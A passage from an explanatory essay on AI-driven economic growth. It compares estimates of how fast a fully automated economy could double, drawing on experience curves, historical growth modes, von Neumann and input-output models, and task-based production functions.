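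The table starts from a doubling time of one year, Forethought's tentative estimate for the first fully automated factories. Doubling monthly instead of yearly means growing 12 times as fast, so the growth rate must double 3.6 times (2^3.6 ≈ 12). It must double 5.7 times to reach weekly doubling and 8.5 times to reach daily doubling. Multiplying each of these numbers by m gives the number of times the stock must double along the way.

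| Doublings of the stock per doubling of the growth rate (m) | Doublings before the pace is monthly | Before it is weekly | Before it is daily | Years until the pace is monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 11 | 17 | 26 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 18 | 29 | 43 | 6.6 |

The calendar time varies only fivefold, but the size of the economy varies far more. By the time the stock doubles monthly, it is 12 times its starting size if m is 1 and about 250,000 times if m is 5. By the time it doubles daily, it is 365 times its starting size if m is 1 and 6.5 trillion times if m is 5. So if costs fall slowly with experience, the economy may run out of land, energy or materials before it grows that fast.

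The range of one to five is narrower than the spread of the estimates behind it. Some estimates for chemicals, energy and agriculture go up to 10, which would mean 36 doublings before the pace became monthly. The idea equation above gives an m of 4 for a fully automated economy with h at 3. This falls within Forethought's range but isn't independent support for it, because both calculations use the same estimate for the whole economy.

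The whole stock also has to become cheaper to replace, not just the robots. In the Cobb-Douglas economy of the last section, where ordinary capital makes up a third of the stock, halving the cost of machine workers alone raises the growth rate by only 59 per cent. Reaching a monthly pace then takes 5 to 27 doublings instead of 4 to 18. Forethought acknowledges that some other kind of capital could hold back growth if its costs fall more slowly and nothing can replace it.

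The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that the number of doublings matters and the number of months does not. In most of the industries behind these curves, production took years to double, and engineers had those years to test changes, find faults and build better equipment. In an economy that doubles every month, an m of 3 means halving the cost of nearly everything in three months, then halving it again in less than two. Machines that think faster than people would shorten the design work, but not the tests of how a bearing wears or how concrete sets.

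### Limits to improvement

Technology may also have a limit. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI might solve the problems of the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond." If the best possible methods make each unit of capital only ten times as productive as today's, growth stops accelerating once the economy reaches that limit, then continues at the constant rate of an AK economy for as long as resources last.

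Growth is eventually limited by the essential inputs that are hardest to improve. Computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants became only modestly more efficient and face a thermodynamic limit. If output needs both, and neither can easily replace the other, slow progress in power plants eventually limits growth. Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If physical tasks are essential, even unlimited intelligence would have only modest direct effects on output. It would bring explosive growth if it could keep finding better ways to do those tasks, but natural laws may limit how much they can be improved.

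Incentives can also slow research. In another of the chapter's models, machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. If each invention replaces the last almost at once, the human researchers earn nothing from their work, so they stop and growth fades. This limit disappears if machines do both steps or if governments pay for the research.

### Acceleration in the historical record

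Davidson argues that growth theory has already described one long acceleration. For most of history, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. Labour was therefore a reproducible input, as it would be again with machine workers. Estimates of world output fit this account. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent.

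From about 1880, people in developed countries began to have fewer children as they became richer. Higher output no longer led to more people, so the feedback between them ended and growth in the richest countries settled at a steady rate. On this view, AI would restore the feedback, with higher output leading to more machines instead of more people. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth (more than 30 per cent a year) by 2100 at about 30 per cent.

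The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. Davidson cites work by the economist Michael Kremer showing that by 1500 their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population, as the theory predicts. Two rankings of five regions would match by chance only once in 120 times, but the regions also differed in climate, land area and much else.

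Extrapolating the historical curve works less well. A power law fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047. Models of this type also imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7 per cent a year, twice the actual rate. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in 1960 by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, fitted a curve to world population that went to infinity in 2026. Population growth has since slowed, so the curve no longer describes it.

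Hanson interprets the same history as a series of steps. In his IEEE Spectrum article, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 60 times faster. He projects a doubling time of a week to a month by assuming that another shift would speed up growth by a similar factor.

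Dividing 15 years by those ratios, 60 and 250, gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months, which is longer than the article's range of a week to a month. The shorter range seems to come from the statistical work behind the article. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The model he prefers treats the change from farming to industry as slow and still only half complete. In that model, industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, and dividing it by the same ratios gives about a week to a month.

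| | Four exponential terms added together | Three exponential terms with gradual changes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Doubling time of the industrial era | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Possible doubling times of the next era | 2.6 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Growth of world output from 1900 to 2000, predicted from data up to 1900 (actual: 37-fold) | 35-fold | 22-fold |

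The two models have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit the data almost equally well, yet their forecasts range from nine days to four years. The model that always gives a doubling time of weeks also did worse at predicting the twentieth century. So even someone who accepts that history moves in steps cannot get a reliable doubling time from it.

The human economy has also been through only two such changes. Hanson adds a third by counting the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, but brain size is not economic output. Two or three cases are too few to show that the speed-up from one era to the next is stable, and no theory explains why growth in a new era should be 60 or 250 times faster than in the last, rather than five or a thousand.

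The data are also poor. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so the economic historian Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson used, calculated early output from rough estimates of population. Davidson accepts that growth may not have accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500. If it didn't, the record contains one large change around the Industrial Revolution and little sign of the long feedback.

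Such data can hardly settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. Hanson found that the best smooth curve of the type von Foerster used had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004, but that curve has fewer adjustable parameters than his own models. David Roodman built a more careful version of the smooth model and found that growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted, which is evidence for steps.

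The earlier changes support Hanson's reply to Caplan that a lack of precedent does not rule out much faster growth, but they are weak evidence of how short a doubling time can become. Farming and industry grew as fast as people multiplied, cleared land and learned new methods. An automated economy would grow as fast as its mines, power stations and factories could reproduce themselves, and industrial data are a more direct way to estimate that pace.

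## The case for about a year: how fast present-day industry could reproduce itself

B, the yearly output of a unit of capital, can be estimated from data on today's industry. The estimate requires knowing how much steel, electricity and machinery go into a machine, and how much machinery it takes to produce that steel and electricity. Government statisticians already collect most of these figures, and the mathematics for turning them into a growth rate dates from the 1930s.

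### Von Neumann's growth model

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy in which people make goods mainly out of other goods. Production can be circular, as when steelworks need machines and machine makers need steel. Each production process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others in one unit of time. Capital is both an input and an output, so a lathe goes into a process and comes out slightly more worn, along with the parts it has cut. Every process has constant returns, meaning that doubling its inputs doubles its outputs.

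Two other assumptions were unrealistic for the economy of the time: that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and that everything beyond the workers' necessities goes back into production. Workers' food counts as an input, like coal for a furnace. Full automation would make the assumption about labour true, because machine workers are goods that other processes produce, but the assumption about natural resources would still be false.

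Suppose the whole economy grows by a factor α in each unit of time while its proportions stay the same. The next round of production then needs α times as much of every good as this round, and only this round's output can supply it. So for every good

total output ≥ α × total input

The good with the lowest ratio of output to input limits the growth factor α. The economy grows fastest when it runs the mix of processes that makes this lowest ratio as high as possible. Von Neumann proved that such a mix always exists and that the highest α is a single number that depends only on the available processes. The equivalent continuous rate, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest balanced growth an economy can sustain with given methods if it reinvests all its output.

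He also proved that the interest factor equals α in equilibrium. If the economy doubles every year, a borrower has to repay double after a year, because the lender could have earned as much by putting the same goods into production.

An economy that starts with a different mix still has reason to move towards the fastest-growing one. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012), a modern restatement, cites results called turnpike theorems, which show that the best long-run paths stay close to the path of fastest growth. Even a society that ultimately wants houses would do best to spend most of a long build-up making machines and steel, and turn to houses near the end.

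### A worked example with machines and energy

Suppose an economy has only two goods, machines and energy, and the machines need no human workers.

- Making one machine a year takes a stock of 0.75 machines.
- Each new machine also takes 0.2 units of energy.
- Producing one unit of energy a year takes a stock of 2.5 machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make one machine a year, the economy needs 0.75 machines in its machine works and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 machines in its power stations, or 1.25 in total. Each year it can therefore make 1/1.25 = 0.8 new machines for every machine it has. Replacing worn-out machines takes 0.1 of this, which leaves

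g = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per year

The economy doubles in just under 12 months, but only if 40 per cent of its machines are in power stations. The table shows this for a stock of 125 machines.

| Share of machines in power stations | Machines made per year | What holds production back | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | Too little energy | 0.30 |
| 40% | 100 | Nothing is in surplus | 0.70 |
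| 50% | 83 | Too few machine works | 0.57 |

When half the machines are in power stations, a third of the energy goes unused. In von Neumann's model, the price of energy would then be zero.

Improving only one sector has a limited effect. If the machine works needed no equipment, the growth rate would rise to 1/0.5 − 0.1 = 1.9, but the economy would still take more than four months to double because its power stations have to double too. For the economy to double in a month, the total equipment needed across both sectors would have to fall from 1.25 machines to 0.12, or about a tenth as much.

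### Measuring a real economy

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to collect such figures for a whole country. His input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. According to AI Frontiers, he used them in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) now publishes tables that cover up to 402 industry groups.

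Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), combined the tables for 2017 with von Neumann's model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used 398 industries and assumed that every dollar of output has one of three uses. Other industries use it up, it replaces worn-out capital, or it adds to the capital stock:

x = U x + W x + g S x

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. The tables U, W and S list what each industry needs from every other per dollar of its own output. U covers materials and services, W covers replacements for worn-out capital, and S covers the stock of buildings and equipment. Household consumption is left out because the aim is to find the fastest possible growth. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a standard result about tables of this kind, guarantees a single rate g at which all the industries can expand together.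 Simple division was enough to find that rate in the example with machines and energy, but 398 industries require a computer.

The data on capital are coarser than the data on purchases. BEA reports capital stocks for about 70 broad industries, so Binder gave each detailed industry the same capital per dollar of output as the broad industry it belongs to. He also added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants to the $27 trillion of private capital, because private industry depends on them.

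Output per machine also depends on how many hours the machine runs. According to the Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*, the agency asks manufacturers for their actual production, their full production capability and the most they could produce in a national emergency. Binder used these answers for factories and other official data for mining, power and construction. He added a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week.

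| How plants run | Growth rate with free labour | With robots and computing at central prices | With both ten times dearer | Doubling time at central prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 15 months |
| At full capacity in present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 12 months |
| Around the clock, with normal stops (emergency level) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 11 months |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 7 months |

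Binder expects an automated economy to run between the emergency level and the theoretical maximum. Robots could repair machines and change tools faster than people do, but hot equipment would still have to cool. Allowing for construction delays and for costlier mining and fuel, he gets growth rates of 0.59 a year at the emergency level and 0.95 at the theoretical maximum, which give doubling times of 14 and 9 months. All these figures assume that people consume nothing. If they reinvested only half of output, the doubling time would be 20 months, according to AI Frontiers.

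The growth rates for intensive use depend slightly on how machines wear out. Binder assumes a machine loses the same value each year however many hours it runs. If wear rose in proportion to output, they would fall by about 0.025 at the emergency level and 0.09 at the theoretical maximum.

### Why cheap workers are not enough

In the Cobb-Douglas economy, cheaper machine workers could speed up growth without limit. In Binder's calculation, even free workers raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61 at present hours, because Binder keeps each industry's equipment per dollar of output at its 2017 level, apart from the adjustment for longer hours. Free workers save the cost of building robots, but industries still need their other equipment, such as the furnaces in a steelworks.

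At his central prices, a $30,000 robot body works around the clock and replaces about four people who cost $70,000 a year each. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130 people. The robot and server capacity needed to replace one manual worker therefore costs about $11,000, roughly 15 per cent of what that worker costs in a year.

Much higher prices would slow growth, however. Binder writes in AI Frontiers that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his own table it lowers the rate by more than 40 per cent. The estimate of computing needs comes from Joseph Carlsmith's work on how much computation the human brain performs, and his plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If his central figure lies in the middle of that range, the upper end is a hundred times higher, well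 beyond the tenfold case. But AI already does some mental work, such as routine translation, far more cheaply than people do, and the cost of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly.

### What the fastest-growing economy makes

Binder's rate of 0.61 is nearly twice the 33 per cent a year that today's mix of capital would allow. He leaves the machines and their working hours unchanged, so the gain comes from changing what the economy makes.

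| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six established industries in the table supply about a tenth of American output today and would supply more than 60 per cent in the fastest-growing economy. A new factory is mostly a building and the machines inside it, and the machines are mostly metal. The output shares are in present-day dollars and would change with prices, but the shift towards heavy industry is too large to depend on the exact figures.

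AI Frontiers measures an economy's doubling by its physical output. It does not convert that output into gross domestic product, because prices would change too much for the conversion to mean anything. By this measure, the growth rate does not depend on whether machines can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. An industrial sector could therefore double every year while haircuts and nursing care grew slowly or not at all. Today's economy would also need several years of heavy investment to reach the fastest-growing mix.

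### Other countries

American industry might be unusually well suited to copying itself, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits they earn elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look faulty. The average growth rate for the other 16 countries is 0.54 per year. Rates range from 0.39 in Germany, where industry would double in 1.8 years, to 0.68 in France, where it would double in one year.

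These tables have only 45 industries, and the lack of detail seems to lower the results. The rate for the United States is 0.54 using the OECD data and 0.61 using the country's own more detailed tables. If other countries' figures are too low by a similar amount, the typical rate is about 0.6.

The agreement makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to the American economy. It is weaker evidence about poorer countries, which use more labour and less capital and might therefore grow faster once labour was cheap. In a comment under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder wrote that he would expect a somewhat higher rate for China for this reason but could find no reliable data.

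### Letting production methods change

The calculation so far assumes that robots take over existing jobs and nothing else changes. Companies would have strong reasons to change their methods, which they chose when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In a sequel, Binder estimated how much faster the economy could grow using only methods that exist today or that American industry used in the past.

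The simplest change is to remove whatever exists only for human workers. A mining company, for example, buys lunches, rents offices for its managers and drives trucks with cabs. Removing such things raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Both figures assume emergency-level hours, robots and computing at central prices, and the shortest construction times builders have achieved. Binder is most confident in this change.

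A second gain comes from using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. When interest is 5 per cent a year, it makes sense to pay more for a machine that lasts 30 years. In an economy that doubles every year, interest is as high as growth, and the economy is a billion times larger by the end of the machine's life. The machine's output in its later years is therefore worth almost nothing today, so it makes sense for the owner to buy a flimsier one and replace it sooner. This change alone raises the rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85. But the AI model Claude estimated how much cheaper each type of equipment could become by judgement, without measurements.

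Companies could also assign more workers to each machine. When machine labour costs about 8 per cent of present wages, half of the industries in Binder's central case more than halve their production equipment per unit of output. The same effect makes growth so fast in the Cobb-Douglas economy, but it is weaker here because studies of factories find an elasticity of substitution below one. Binder warns against taking his figures for this effect too seriously, since those studies looked at small changes in wages and he applies them to a fall of more than 90 per cent.

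Better management adds less. A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of that gap, but half of the improvement saves labour, which is already cheap.

With free labour, the American production methods of 1947 would have allowed more than twice the growth rate of today's methods. Manufacturers have since replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. A steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment is a poor investment when wages are high, but becomes a good one when cheap robots can do the workers' jobs.

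Binder identified 97 goods, such as electricity and aluminium, that are similar enough to compare across the decades. For each one, a computer program chose the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. This brings the calculation closer to von Neumann's original problem, which has more processes than goods and requires choosing between them. Each method comes with the supporting industries of its time, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 also needs 1972 construction methods. Only the 2017 economy can make robots and computers, and it supplies them to the rest.

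| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without what exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more workers per machine | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without what exists only for human workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
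| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and shorter-lived equipment as well | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The historical comparison is fragile. BEA warns that its older tables "should not be used as a time series", because industry definitions changed and the tables do not include later revisions of the national accounts. The warning applies most directly to the finding that the possible growth rate has more than halved since 1947. It matters less for the rate of 1.12, for which Binder used older methods only for goods he could compare in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. The rates of 1.69 and above also rely on goods that have changed over the decades and on goods he could compare only by inflation-adjusted value.

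Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling in four to eight months. Doubling every month needs a rate of 8.3 per year, about four times the top of that range. Doubling every week needs 18 times the top of the range, and doubling every day needs more than 120 times. Full automation with known methods is therefore enough for explosive growth by the usual definition, but doubling every month would need better technology.

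### Estimates from factories and robots

Two simpler methods give similar answers. In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar start from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures as billions.) They conclude that capital could double in about two years. Strictly, two years is how long the existing capital takes to add value equal to its own. If new capital starts producing at once, the doubling time is about 17 months.

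They then adjust the estimate. Running factories day and night speeds up growth by about as much as the cost of labour, which the figures leave out, would slow it. Better management by AI could speed up growth by a factor of two to four. They settle on a year or less. But the calculation covers only manufacturing, and a factory's value added does not include the mines and power stations that supply it. Binder's tables do include them, so his estimate is stronger.

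Davidson and Hadshar's other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and the robot does six times as much by working day and night at the pace of a highly productive person. It therefore earns $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the maker spreads that cost over ten years of production, but the number of robots has to double in one year, the price of each robot has to cover ten times as much of it. This and the expense of rapid factory construction raise the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI for design and management could lower it to about one year.

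William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar calculation without the correction for factories. Their robot also costs $100,000, replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year and works five times as many hours. After $25,000 of running costs it earns $225,000 a year, so it pays for itself in less than six months. They also consider automated factories that can copy themselves in two years. If three-quarters of the factories do so while the rest make other goods, their number doubles about every two and a half years.

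Robots make up only 1.4 per cent of what Binder's fastest-growing economy produces, so a robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast the whole economy can grow. That depends mostly on how quickly the economy can reproduce its buildings, machinery, metals and energy supply.

The estimates are not fully independent either. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the comparison of factory output with capital, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his work. The rough calculation and the detailed one both give about a year, but mistakes in the data and assumptions they share could affect both.

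### Objections to the method

An economy reproduces itself with physical goods, but the tables record dollar values. This alone does not cause an error if each industry makes one uniform product. In the example with machines and energy, suppose the price of energy doubles. Building a machine then takes twice as many dollars' worth of energy, but producing each dollar's worth of energy takes half as many machines. The two changes cancel, and the growth rate remains 0.7.

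The problem is more serious when an industry makes many different products. A dollar spent on machinery might buy part of a lawnmower or part of a machine tool, and the table counts both as the same good. Using 398 industries instead of 45 reduces but does not eliminate the problem, and the difference between the two American estimates suggests that an error of around 10 per cent is possible. Where companies report their profits can also distort financial data, which is why Ireland's rate of 1.14 is about twice the average.

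The way statisticians value capital may cause a larger error. Binder uses the depreciated value of the capital stock, in which an old machine counts for less than a new one. If an old machine still produces as much as a new one, this understates the cost of equipping a factory from scratch and makes growth look too fast. Binder notes that much of measured depreciation reflects machines going out of date rather than wearing out, so the concern applies to at least part of the stock. Such machines would also need replacing less often, which would partly offset the overestimate of growth.

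The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy. Many parts in American machines are imported, and the table assumes that making them takes as much capital as similar production in the United States. The results for other countries are somewhat reassuring, because many of those imports come from economies with similar growth rates.

None of these problems seems large enough to change the doubling time from one year to one month or 15 years. For industry to double in a month, the tables would have to overstate the capital it needs by a factor of about ten, and the calculation already leaves out land and household consumption, which would slow growth.

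A different objection came from a reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder. The reader commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, "but say very little about its likelihood." This is true of the tables, which give a maximum growth rate for an economy that has already automated its work. They don't show whether anyone will build such an economy or how much of its output people would reinvest.

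Binder's answer in AI Frontiers relies on competition between countries, as Hanson's reply to Caplan did. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival, so he expects at least one country to go ahead. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but it is political and lacks the precision of the industrial data. Binder also assumes that machines can do every job at mines, steelworks and building sites.

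## The case for slow growth: work that machines do not take over

Sceptical economists mostly accept the algebra of the AK model but doubt that all labour will become reproducible. They argue that if part of production still needs people, that part will hold back the rest, however fast machines multiply.

Computing is the favourite example of those who expect slow growth. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones notes that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person has nevertheless kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, its average over the past 150 years.

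Radiology is a smaller example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this to the work they do besides reading scans.

### Tasks that need one another

Economists describe such work with a production function made up of tasks:

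Y = (w₁Y₁^((e−1)/e) + w₂Y₂^((e−1)/e) + …)^(e/(e−1))

Y₁ is the amount of the first task that gets done, w₁ is its weight, and so on for the others. The letter e now stands for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not the number 2.718. If e is below one, the exponent (e−1)/e is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as more of the task gets done. The terms for the scarce tasks remain and keep output finite.

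When e is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the formula is the same as the one for average speed on a journey with several legs. A faster plane doesn't shorten the drive to the airport, so even if the flight were instant, the journey would still take as long as the drive.

Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs. In a competitive market, s is also the group's share of the sum inside the brackets. If machines then do these tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, the group's terms vanish and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former value. Raising that to the power outside the brackets gives the largest possible rise in output:

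new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(e/(1−e))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third. The last two rows of the table extend it to much wider automation.

| Share of costs that becomes free | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
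| One-third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

(Conversable Economist describes the 19 per cent gain from cognitive work as the result of automating half of all inputs. It comes from automating half of labour, which is a third of all inputs.)

A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so an economy would reach that ceiling within four months if it kept doubling every month, but its growth would slow well before then. The next table shows the case where s is 90 per cent, e is 0.5 and the output of the automated tasks doubles every month.

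| Month | Output of automated tasks | Total output | Rise during the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 69% |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 53% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.4 | 36% |

Total output never quite doubles in a month, even at the start.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people do nothing once machines take over their work. Suppose instead that people did all the tasks before automation, were equally productive at each, and now move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, and the exponent rises from e/(1−e) to 1/(1−e). With the same s and e, the ceiling rises from ten times the original output to 100 times, or 6.6 doublings. Even so, a full year of monthly doubling would be possible only if people's remaining tasks made up less than 1.6 per cent of the total at an e of 0.5,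 or 0.3 per cent at an e of 0.3.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on e, which nobody has measured well. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, citing a survey of studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about that level. The elasticity between tasks should be no higher, because companies can also replace labour by handing whole tasks to machines. They add that computers' share of business income has fallen from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent despite an enormous increase in computing power, as we would expect if the elasticity is below one. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below one to above one, where there is no ceiling.

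### Whether partial automation is enough

In *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu debated in 2023 whether AI that can do most or all human work would bring explosive growth. They defined this as growth of at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20 per cent a year, for at least a decade. Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, and Besiroglu put it at 65 per cent.

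Clancy argues from a simple model of invention in which every task has to be done and none can replace another. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the other half take as long as before. Retraining the displaced researchers doubles the workforce on those tasks, so progress becomes only twice as fast. If instead, each year, machines take over 1 per cent of tasks but invention gets harder and each task needs 1 per cent more hours, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 per cent a year. The model thus explains how a century of automation could leave the growth rate unchanged.

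Besiroglu replied that plentiful machines can partly make up for scarce people. He estimated that if AI could do 75 per cent of tasks, ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human workers. Computer chips make such an increase easy. The task formula gives a roughly similar result. With an e of 0.3, doing ten times as much of three-quarters of the tasks multiplies output by 1.8.

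He also argued that automation could raise output tenfold or a hundredfold even if people still did a quarter of tasks. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, a tenfold rise requires an e of at least 0.4, and a hundredfold rise requires at least 0.7. The lower figure is plausible, but the higher one is above most of the estimates Jones and Tonetti cite. A tenfold rise over a decade or so would meet the debaters' definition of explosive growth, but if output doubled every month, the rise would be over in less than four months.

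Clancy objected that dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators all lost tasks to machines that companies could build in any number, yet growth did not speed up. Rising wages also gave companies more and more reason to automate the remaining work. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes around them, while one AI system might take over many tasks at once. Progress in AI also depends more on computing power, which grows with investment, than on human ingenuity. He expected the last bottlenecks to make growth more abrupt, because removing them would allow all the productivity gains they had blocked.

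Both men agreed that explosive growth most likely needs either faster automation than in the past or complete automation.

### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much past growth came from automation. In their model, both people and machines can do any task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. The March 2026 version of their paper covers American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software) from 1987 to 2017.

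Official statistics cover output, inputs and income shares, but not which tasks machines do. The two economists therefore had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, which implies that machines took over an average of 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

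The next step splits the growth of productivity, meaning output growth that larger amounts of capital and labour do not explain:

productivity growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × machines' lead

General improvement covers people getting better at their tasks and any gains that affect all tasks. Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people do. In percentage points a year, the figures for private business are

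1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

So nearly all productivity growth came from machines improving at the tasks they do, but this could continue only if machines kept taking over new tasks. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines for old ones, the old tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero. Better machines would then have added almost nothing to growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared.

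This estimate is fragile. If the true rate of automation is half of ChatGPT's figure, machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points instead of 3.6. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the main weakness of their results. That version, with an e of 0.5, attributed essentially all productivity growth to automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, attributed around half of economic growth to automation.

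### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement.

| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
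| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |

In the January version, if past patterns continue, output per person is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060 than it would be with constant growth. The March version lowers the figure for 2060 to 13 per cent. Jones's slides from May show somewhat faster growth than the March version in both simulations.

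Each simulation has three variants. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes, as in an AK economy with improving technology. In another, people keep 3 per cent of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the simulation that continues past patterns, the three variants look almost the same for 75 years. In the faster simulation, output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always stay human.

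In the third variant, the long-run outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti approximate as

(people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1 − e)) / growth of output

Growth explodes if this number is above one. With past patterns it is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or 0.98, and the full model gives 0.95. Even at 0.95, growth would rise very slowly to 19 per cent a year. An automation rate of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7 would push the approximation above one. An estimate from ChatGPT is too imprecise to settle a difference that small, so the accounting does not show that growth would stay finite. The finding that growth stays slow for the next few decades is more robust, because even in the computer-industry case, where the number is about two, the explosion takes some 40 years.

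### Whether the model builds in slow automation

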